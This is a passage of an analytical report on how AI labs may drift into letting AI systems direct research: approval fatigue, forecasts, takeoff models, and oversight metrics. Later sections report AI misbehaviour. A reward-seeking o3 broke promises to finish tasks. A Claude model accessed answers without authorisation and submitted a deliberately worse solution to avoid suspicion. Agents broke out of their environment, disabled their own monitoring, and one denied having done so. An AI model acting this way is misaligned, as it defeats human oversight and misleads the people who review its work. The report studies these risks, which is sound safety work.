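A lab can also hand over choices without anyone weighing the two sides of the rule and deciding to do so. Suppose a researcher has five hours a week to review experiments that an AI proposes. With ten proposals a week, each gets half an hour, enough to read the plan and compare it with past results. With 60, each gets five minutes. With 300, each gets one minute, and the researcher is probably checking little more than the title and the budget.

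The researcher keeps approving experiments in the same way as the number of proposals rises from 10 to 300, but at some point the approvals stop being real judgements. Nobody at the lab could say when the handover took place.

Something like this has already happened to technical support at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers got help with failing experiments. OpenAI says attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

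It describes no decision to make agents the usual source of help, and researchers apparently just began asking them. Fixing infrastructure is very different from directing research, but the example suggests why drift can be hard to reverse. Once a team has stopped its sessions, researchers who would rather ask a person have fewer people to ask.

Drift is likely to make a handover happen sooner, because a researcher who skims a proposal keeps all the time saved and bears little of the loss if the proposal is bad. Habit can also delay a handover, as it did for the researchers who kept tuning hyperparameters by hand. But agents now produce proposals whether or not anyone has changed their habits, and reading a proposal properly takes more effort than approving it.

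Rules that require human approval may not prevent research direction from drifting to AI systems. Field and colleagues cite one such rule from an international statement, the Beijing Consensus: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". A lab would probably comply with this rule even if someone approved 300 experiments after spending only a minute on each.

The AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such red lines, or limits that should trigger a strong response, are a good idea. One warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it follows the danger it was meant to prevent. For example, an inspector can easily check for a required signature but can't tell from it whether the signer made a real decision. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency. For drift, it would be useful to know how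 long people spend on each proposal and how many they change, but labs don't publish these figures.

### What the dated forecasts predict

Forecasters mostly give dates for when AI will be able to do research without human help, and are much less specific about when a lab will let it do so.

OpenAI has kept its target date but changed how it describes the goal. In October 2025 it set a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan* quoted Pachocki's definition, "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the system would be fully autonomous.

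In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote instead that by March 2028 AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as backing away from full autonomy. In September, OpenAI described an AI researcher that can work under human supervision.

The first version of OpenAI's goal set a date for when the system would have a certain ability. Later versions add a promise about what the system will be permitted to do, and their wording leaves open whether OpenAI also expects less of it. Kahn says the 2028 researcher could set its own research questions, which would include some problem selection, but OpenAI's September description doesn't mention this. OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had met its intern goal on time, and it will presumably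 judge the 2028 goal the same way.

Clark wrote in May 2026 that there was a more than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. By this he meant a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so the forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do. He expected someone to demonstrate it within a year or two with a smaller model, because frontier models are much more expensive and take many people to build.

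His evidence was mostly about carrying out research. He cited METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Those estimates rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

Clark didn't think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but argued it might not need to. In his view, the field mostly advances when people make a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If he is right, AI could build its own successor while people are still better at choosing research problems. A lab that followed the rule would then keep people to choose problems, even though it could do without them. If progress depends more on rare insights than he thinks, 2028 is more likely to be too early.

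In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to largely automate AI research within four years, and about 50% within eight. He meant the capability existing, "not necessarily being used". At the time, AI could do software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and he thought the trend pointed to eight- or sixteen-hour tasks in a little under two years. By Clark's figures, AI reached that range sooner. Greenblatt had allowed for rapid progress on such tasks, so this doesn't show that his probabilities were too low, but he gave them before that progress happened.

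Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He left open what they would decide. He also seemed to expect an explicit decision, but there may never be one if labs hand over research direction gradually enough.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs, four who had left them and nine academics. Seventeen described a similar sequence in which AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of it while people keep the overall direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor predicted that in the last stage people would become the bottleneck and companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". The professor expected companies to hand over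 research willingly, but did not say when.

The group agreed much less about timing, and the study gives no typical forecast. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Lab staff have watched the technology improve firsthand, and one former lab researcher recalled that past objections had proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and labs have an incentive to impress investors. Even if the academics are right, the lab researchers' beliefs may have more influence on when a handover happens, because a lab that expects AI to take over research will prepare for it and may trust AI sooner.

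One lab scientist suggested watching for AI that could do forty-hour tasks, which he thought might take another five doublings in task length. By Clark's figures, AI was within two doublings of forty hours by early 2026. However, 15 of the 25 interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. Task length measures progress in carrying out research much better than progress in having ideas or judging them.

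The sample may also be skewed, which limits its value as a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten came through personal contacts, some of them from an AI safety training programme. This may partly explain why 20 of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

| Who | When they said it | Forecast or goal | Ability or permission |
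|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025, revised June and September 2026 | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Ability at first, later with a promise of human supervision |
| Clark | May 2026 | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Ability |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | About 25% within four years, 50% within eight | Ability |
| Kaplan | December 2025 | A decision between 2027 and 2030 | Permission, with no prediction of the answer |
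| Field and colleagues' interviewees | August and September 2025 | A common sequence but no common date | Mostly ability |

Clark's 60% is the chance that AI will be able to do research without human direction by the end of 2028, not the chance that a lab will let it. If a lab with such a system had a 50% chance of letting it do so by then, the chance of both would be 30%. The chance that a lab hands over its research could be higher than that, because a lab might do so before the AI is ready, and none of these forecasts covers that case.

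All the forecast dates refer to AI doing most or all of the research process. A lab could let AI choose small experiments much earlier. Based on TasteVal's figures, this would already make sense for a lab that is short of compute, provided the experiments have clear scores and the agents can't reach anything outside their test environment.

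## How the handover affects the speed of AI progress

A lab that lets AI choose its experiments no longer has to wait for people to choose them, and the AI may choose better. Both would help the lab develop more capable AI sooner, and that AI could then do the next round of research even faster. Forecasters use the term "takeoff speed" for how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does most of this work. Some of their models now account for how well AI chooses research, but they mostly leave out whether a lab would let it choose.

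### Waiting for a person

Suppose a researcher takes a day to decide on an experiment and two days to write the code, and the experiment runs for two days. One cycle takes five days. If agents write the code in a tenth of a day, the cycle falls to 3.1 days. If an AI also makes the decision in minutes, the cycle falls to 2.1 days.

| | Decide | Implement | Run | Total days | Decision's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
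| People do everything | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20% |
| Agents write the code | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.1 | 32% |
| Agents write the code and decide | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 0% |
| Agents write the code, experiments run four times faster | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 63% |
| The same, and agents decide | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0% |

A lab gains more from handing over the decision as the rest of its research speeds up, because the person always takes one day to decide and that day becomes a larger share of the cycle. When people did everything, an instant decision would have made research 1.25 times as fast. Once agents write the code, an instant decision makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and with half-day experiments it would make research 2.7 times as fast.

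Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the limit. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies it to AI research. If f is the share of the original work that now takes almost no time, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

The decision took a fifth of the original cycle, so a lab that automated everything else (f = 0.8) could go at most five times as fast. If it automated 99% of the cycle (f = 0.99), the limit would be 100 times as fast.

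A person can handle more than one experiment at a time, though, and in METR's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do. If each experiment takes a researcher one day of work instead of three, the researcher can choose three experiments in the time one used to take. With enough chips, the lab could then run three times as many experiments without handing any choices to AI.

The researcher can also choose the next experiment while the current one runs. The chips then finish an experiment about every two days, roughly as often as if an AI made the decisions. But when a result arrives, the next experiment has already been chosen, so the researcher can only use the result to choose the one after that, which finishes four days after the result arrives. If the researcher waited for each result before choosing, the first experiment to use it would finish after 3.1 days, or after 2.1 days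 if an AI made the choice.

Queuing therefore suits experiments that don't depend on one another, such as trying twenty ways to filter the same data, but is much less useful for following up a surprising result. Extra chips don't help with follow-up either, because they let the team run more experiments at once but don't shorten the wait for each result.

A researcher can get around part of this by writing conditional plans, such as "if the filter helps, try it on more languages, and if not, repeat the rare languages less". An agent could follow the plan overnight, and a person would still have judged every experiment. But if each experiment can turn out in two ways, the researcher has to plan 14 follow-up experiments to cover the next three steps and 62 to cover the next five. Conditional plans can therefore probably cover a night or a weekend, but not a month.

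Labs choose research problems too rarely for the choice to slow research much today. Suppose a lab's leaders spend two weeks choosing a problem that then occupies a team for 50 weeks. Even if the team waits for the decision, the wait takes up only about 4% of the total time. If the research went ten times as fast, the 50 weeks would become five, and the same decision would take up about 29%. Ranking projects only once a month would cause a similar problem, because a project that was no longer promising could consume as much work as ten months of research does today before anyone reviewed it.

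### Better choices in the AI Futures Model

The cycle calculation treats every experiment as equally useful. The AI Futures Model doesn't. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, and it calculates how much research a lab gets done as

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput, the rate at which the lab can run experiments, depends on both coding labour and experimental compute. Adding coding labour helps less and less if compute doesn't grow with it. Taste is the average value of the chosen experiments. The forecasters' middle estimates put the taste of a top human researcher at about four times that of a median one. AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

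Meanwhile, improvements become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of the efficiency of a lab's AI software takes twice as much research effort as the last. If AI's taste has become 2.2 times as good in the meantime, the next doubling takes 2/2.2, or 91%, as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If taste has become only 1.8 times as good, the next doubling takes 11% longer, and progress slows down. The forecasters call it a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling quicker than the last.

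Jaffe and Sherburn tested what TasteVal would imply for this model. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On TasteVal, models' compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had used estimates under which taste doubles about every 8 points. The AI Futures Project estimates current progress at about 15 points a year, so a year's progress would make AI's taste 9.6 times as good on the TasteVal trend, or 3.7 times as good on Kokotajlo's estimates.

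With that one change, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that it arrives before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the recent trend continues, that taste improves as quickly on a frontier lab's experiments as on small ones that use a single chip, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at choosing experiments. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since nobody has measured AI's progress at choosing problems nearly as well as its progress at choosing experiments. All the other inputs are Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026.

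The trend is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the rate Kokotajlo was already using, so the true change to his forecast could be close to zero. After early TasteVal results, Eli Lifland raised by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, and Kokotajlo left his unchanged because it was already higher.

In the model, an AI replaces each researcher as soon as its taste is better than theirs, with no delay for permission. The AI Futures Project says its dates apply only if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The 88% therefore applies to a lab that hands over each choice as soon as AI is better at it. In a lab where people made every choice and ignored AI's advice, improvements in AI's taste would add nothing to research, so there could be no taste-only singularity. Real labs will be somewhere between the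 two, because researchers who keep the decision still take some of the advice.

### When progress would sustain itself

Economists have approached the same question with less detail about research and more about returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat ability and permission as separate things. "Automatability does not imply automation", they write, because companies may be slow to adopt AI or regulation may keep people in the work. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if the amount of human labour and computing power stayed fixed. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

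return to research × research effort gained from AI capability × capability gained from algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a lab can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Each of the three numbers is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This makes the return to research about 1, which means a lab needs twice the research effort to keep the same pace after each doubling of efficiency. Their figures also imply that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. So progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double the research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for progress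 to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than labour.

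But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their estimate also leaves out research taste. In the original model, a more capable AI helps only by doing more research work with the same computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn added a second benefit, which is that an AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment:

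gain per ECI point = γ × (share of research spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share of research spending on experiments that AI directs)

Here γ is the gain in an AI researcher's output per ECI point, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. The 0.151 is TasteVal's doubling every 4.6 points, written as a growth rate per point. The sum has to exceed 0.154, the exact form of the 15% threshold. With γ at 0.25, the formula gives these results:

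| Research spending | Who directs the experiments | Gain per ECI point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on AI researchers, half on experiments | A few people, at negligible cost | 0.125 | No |
| Half on AI researchers, half on experiments | AI | 0.200 | Yes |
| A third each on AI researchers, experiments and human researchers | AI | 0.134 | No |

In the first two cases the lab spends its money the same way, but progress sustains itself only if AI directs the experiments. A partial handover could be enough, because with this value of γ the lab would reach the threshold once AI directed about 38% of its spending on experiments.

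Jaffe and Sherburn worked through the full range of estimates and found that if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself whenever γ is above about 0.21, for almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only when γ is in the upper half of its range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A third is a plausible share, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about that much of the cost of training a model.

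Keeping people on the payroll wouldn't necessarily prevent an acceleration. Spending is a poor measure of who directs research, since two executives can choose every project while their pay is a tiny fraction of the lab's budget, and hundreds of well-paid researchers can approve whatever an AI proposes. The formula also leaves out time. A person who holds up every experiment for a day costs almost nothing in salary but lengthens the cycle from 2.1 days to 3.1.

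If a lab hands over only some kinds of choice, progress could speed up and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI-directed research cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency less than doubles, and further work on the same process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model. A lab that lets AI direct only the easily scored research should therefore expect rapid gains that shrink once the remaining problems are in areas where people still choose the research direction.

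### If chips are the limit

Many researchers doubt that decisions are the bottleneck in research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, held in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each person at their company had 30 AI copies who could do the same work and think 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much mental labour. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would become only 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

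In the five-day cycle, for example, if deciding and coding took no time, the two days of running would remain, so research would be only 2.5 times as fast.

The interviewees disagreed about how much it would help to make better choices. One thought that many people were already excellent at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how good anyone can get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case an AI that picked more of those would make a great difference. On compute allocation, one view was that labs already use their GPUs very efficiently, especially for large experiments, and another was that executives can't take in enough information about their own company to direct it well.

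The sample was only five people from Forethought's own professional network, and they answered before agents could run experiments. But Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress, so their doubts about an extreme speed-up don't come from general scepticism about AI.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labs can replace compute with research labour. If the two are good substitutes, a lab with a fixed number of chips could keep speeding up by adding AI researchers, but if they are strong complements, the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that a lab could learn more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would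 go with twice as much of each.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that the compute an experiment needs can fall. Better algorithms have already reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the compute needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18. If AI keeps finding such improvements, the same chips can run more experiments, and each can finish sooner. Eth and Davidson conclude that limited compute would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating.

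The weakness of this reply is that labs tend to use the savings for larger experiments. They may have to, because some methods help only large models. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lab that relied on small, fast experiments could miss many of the best improvements.

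One contributor to the online discussion *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* answers the compute objection differently, arguing that a lab with better research taste needs fewer experiments to make the same progress. With enough taste, an AI could infer the next design from experiments that people had already run. Today's models are far from this, judging by how poorly they predict results on TasteVal, but smaller improvements in taste can still help a lab make more progress with the same number of chips.

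So a shortage of compute makes the time people spend deciding matter less and the quality of their decisions matter more. If chips are always busy and a queue of experiments is waiting, a day's delay in choosing the next one barely slows research. A useless experiment still wastes as much compute as ever, and the lab can't make up for it by running more. If Eth and Davidson are right and experiments become much faster, a day's delay matters again, as in the last two rows of the first table. Either way, the lab gains from a handover if AI chooses better than people do, but if it doesn't and chips are the limit, the lab gains almost nothing.

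### How much a delay would matter

None of these models estimates the effect of delaying the handover, but TasteVal gives a rough idea for experiment selection. It implies that human choice wastes 57% of the compute used for small, clearly scored experiments. If such experiments take up a tenth of a lab's experimental compute, a year's delay would waste about three weeks' worth of experiments. If they take up all of it, the loss would be nearly seven months' worth. The lower figure is more realistic today, because TasteVal tested only small experiments. The loss would be smaller if researchers used AI's advice while they waited, and larger if AI's advantage grew during the year.

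The loss from delaying handover could build up if progress would otherwise sustain itself, because every improvement that depends on earlier ones would also come later. But a lab that waits a year should end up no more than about a year behind. After that year, it should have at least as many chips and at least as capable an AI as when it began to wait, so it can do whatever it could have done a year earlier. A delay in handover can therefore postpone a takeoff by up to the length of the delay, but only a permanent delay could prevent one.

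Delaying the handover slows AI progress significantly only if all the leading labs delay. If one lab waits and an equally capable rival doesn't, AI progress as a whole slows very little.

A later handover would probably speed up research more abruptly. Suppose AI's choices would let a lab do research twice as fast today, and this advantage doubles every six months, which is half the rate on TasteVal. A lab that hands over now immediately doubles its speed, then rises to eight times its old speed over the next year. A lab that waits a year jumps straight to eight times its old speed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so the lab that waits may also be giving its AI control of more than three times as many chips. If the AI has a flaw, such as mistaking noise for progress or gaming its score, the lab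 that hands over now has a chance to find it while research is still fairly slow.

The jump could be smaller in practice. The lab that waits does less research during the year, so its AI may not improve as much. Its researchers will also have followed some of the AI's suggestions, which gives the lab part of the benefit early. A lab where people already approve nearly everything an AI proposes would hardly speed up when it removed the approval step. The jump would be most abrupt if a lab strictly banned using the AI's choices and then lifted the ban on a fixed date.

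Training time also spreads out the effects of a handover, because a better training method makes the AI more capable only after the lab has used it to train a new model, which can take months. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model, very fast takeoffs became less likely. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also sets a minimum of six months for part of the takeoff in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that the forecasting model doesn't include. A sudden handover could therefore speed up research within days, but the AI directing it would improve in steps several months apart.

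A lab can avoid most of the jump by handing over gradually, for instance by letting AI direct 10% of its spending on experiments in the first month and adding another 10% each month if the results hold up. The handover would then take ten months. But in the earlier example, progress became self-sustaining once AI directed 38% of that spending, a share this lab would pass in the fourth month. The lab would need to look for signs of acceleration well before then, while people still directed most of its experiments.

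## Whether a human who approves still directs the research

During a gradual handover, people can catch an AI's bad choices only if they have time to look for them. Suppose agents propose forty experiments a day, and a researcher needs ten minutes to read each plan, compare it with past results and decide whether it is worth the computing power. Reviewing them all would take 6.7 hours and leave little of the working day for research, and few people would keep that up for long.

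### What gives way

A researcher with only two hours might skim all forty proposals at three minutes each. That is enough time to notice a budget ten times too large or an experiment the team ran last week, but the researcher would probably miss an overlap between the test data and the training data, because only the details of the plan would show it. Language models also write fluently about weak ideas, so a bad plan may not look bad at a glance.

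The researcher could instead read twelve of the day's forty proposals carefully and let the other 28 run. The lab would then have handed those 28 choices to the AI system, but if the researcher picks the twelve at random, the lab can estimate how good the rest are. Over 20 working days, the researcher reads 240 proposals. If 12 of them deserve rejection, about 28 of the 560 unread ones probably did too, and the lab can decide whether stopping 28 bad experiments a month is worth more reading time. When experiments differ a lot in size, it makes sense to read the largest first. If ten of the forty proposals account for 70% of the compute, reading them takes 100 minutes and leaves time for two others chosen at random.

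A researcher who approves proposals in batches of five will more often let an experiment run despite doubts about it, because stopping it means holding up four others. This happens even if the review time per proposal stays the same, as it does with eight batches of fifteen minutes each, which still allow three minutes per proposal.

Approval stops being a judgement when the researcher would approve a bad proposal about as readily as a good one. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad and every experiment needs the researcher's approval. A researcher who approves 95% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones cuts the share of bad experiments from 10% to 3.4%. A researcher who approves 99% of good proposals and 90% of bad ones cuts it only to 9.2%.

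A high approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer checks proposals carefully, because a careful reviewer working with a very good AI would also approve nearly everything. The lab could find out by adding proposals it knows are bad to the queue, without telling the reviewer, and counting how many are approved. It would have to repeat this test for each new model, since people tend to check less as the AI gets better.

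### Careful approval without direction

Even a reviewer who reads every proposal may not be choosing the direction of the research. Suppose thirty of forty proposals are about filtering training data, and each is sensible on its own. A careful reviewer may approve them all, and the team will then spend most of its compute on data filtering even though no one decided that it should.

To prevent this, someone has to decide before the proposals arrive how much compute each line of research should get. Google's data centre operators kept a similar role by setting the limits within which the AI controlled the cooling. A researcher who spends twenty minutes a day on these allocations, and on the ideas the AI considered but left out, will probably influence the research more than one who spends the same time reading two more proposals.

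### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If the forty proposals need 400 minutes of reading a day and get 120, the gap is 280 minutes.

More staff won't necessarily close the gap, because a company with enough people to do the checking may still decide that it costs too much or takes too long. Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave detailed logs and can help people read them. If that cut the time per proposal to three minutes, the researcher could read all forty properly in two hours. But agents can also produce more proposals, use methods that people find hard to follow, and leave researchers with too little hands-on experience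 to spot errors.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects, but most would not reveal an unannounced handover of research direction. A rising share of spending on compute, for instance, could just reflect larger training runs. Four of the metrics are more promising.

| What the lab would record | Sign of an unannounced handover | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
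| How AI took part in high-stakes decisions, from staff surveys | Staff adopt most AI recommendations without significant changes | Staff may understate the AI's part |
| How researchers spend their time | Review time per AI proposal falls | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Which actions AI may take, and with whose approval | None, if the formal rule stays the same | Approval can be "perfunctory" |
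| Defects in AI output, by level of human review | Reviewed work has as many defects as unreviewed work | People disagree about what counts as a defect in research |

The list of permissions would be most informative when read with the time records, because neither alone would show whether people still choose the experiments. If the rules require a person to approve every experiment but the typical approval takes 40 seconds, the lab has probably handed that choice to the AI system.

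The survey on high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring research direction, since it covers launching training runs and dividing compute among teams. One of its questions is whether the AI drew up the options people chose from. But Chan and colleagues rate the results as highly sensitive, because they would reveal a company's strategy, and suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments. They consider time records less sensitive, so the public is more likely to see those.

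They also warn that most of these metrics measure automation only after it has happened. If people still set the high-level research direction and everything else is automated, handing that last task to AI could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A government that waited for a large jump in the metrics could therefore miss the most important handover.

### Proposals written to win approval

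Reading proposals carefully helps less if the AI has learned to write the kind that people approve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related tendency, in which a model does whatever it thinks its grader rewards. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn this tendency instead of learning to do what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

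Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

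A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

Unlike models that labs release, these versions had no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would remove the tendency. Training cannot penalise a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants, because it scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

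A person who approves research proposals has much the same role as a grader, though the study didn't test proposals. Suppose a lab trains its agents to write proposals that its researchers will approve, and hurried researchers tend to approve plans that confidently predict a large gain. The agents would learn to predict large gains. The approval rate might rise from 70% to 90% while the share of experiments that find something useful stays at 30%. A manager who looked only at approvals would conclude that the AI had earned more freedom.

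Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model adapted its work in case someone checked it. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

An AI's tendency to please its grader should do the least harm in small experiments with a score that is hard to cheat, because there it can please the grader only by getting good results. The tendency could do much more harm when the AI chooses which problems to study, because for years a lab may have only people's opinions to judge those choices by.

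The aims of an AI that chooses experiments can also affect later models, because experiments help determine which training data, rewards and safety methods a lab adopts. The AI can have this effect without intending it. If it keeps proposing methods that do well with graders, the next model may be slightly more inclined to please graders, even if a person approved every experiment.

### How OpenAI's staff used their authority

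OpenAI's staff stopped or restricted AI research several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after agents broke out in July, staff shut down the company's training environments and stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the paused work one workload at a time to decide what could safely resume.

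OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning had ended by mid-August, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. People could therefore still stop very expensive work when they had a strong reason, though in this case they acted only after the agents had broken out.

The August restrictions on Astra had a much smaller effect on the total amount of research, because other models made up for about 85% of the drop in Astra's compute. OpenAI's percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as much compute as Astra in the workloads the company analysed. If Astra started with 100 chips and the others with 293, Astra would fall to about 41 and the others would rise to about 343, so the total would fall by only about 2%.

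OpenAI expects that whenever a lab introduces new controls, staff will find another use for the compute, because it remains valuable. In a lab where agents propose most of the experiments, they would probably propose the replacements too. A person who cancelled a project would then have stopped it without choosing what the lab did instead.

After the July incident, OpenAI made pausing the default when its staff are unsure whether to stop work. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

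Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop work, whereas an ordinary veto lets work continue until someone objects. The rule is also expensive, because monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. It applies only to suspected security breaches, so it wouldn't help with a dull or badly chosen experiment.

In October, agents weakened the monitoring itself. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack history, and it treated that as a reason to silence the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project. That agent then told the programmer that it had not done so.

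According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

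These cases are too few to show how often agents do this, and they involved safety monitoring rather than the choice of experiments. But they suggest two problems with directing research by approving proposals. An agent may treat approval of a plan as permission for steps the approver never considered, and a reviewer who relies on the agent's account of its work may be misled.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called this decline in monitorability serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), although the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

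### Greenblatt's conditions for deferring

If people can't review everything, a lab needs some other reason to trust the AI's choices. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sets out what should be true before a lab defers fully to AI systems. The systems must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate. They must do good work even on open-ended problems where nobody can check the answer and feedback is poor. They must also remain open to correction by a group of people or a human-run institution, which would still make the decisions about humanity's long-term future.

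The AI doesn't have to meet these conditions perfectly at the start. Greenblatt hopes that a good enough AI would make the next one wiser and better aligned, and so on. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". If the first AI starts well inside it, he puts the chance of success at perhaps over 90%, even if the AI has only about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects.

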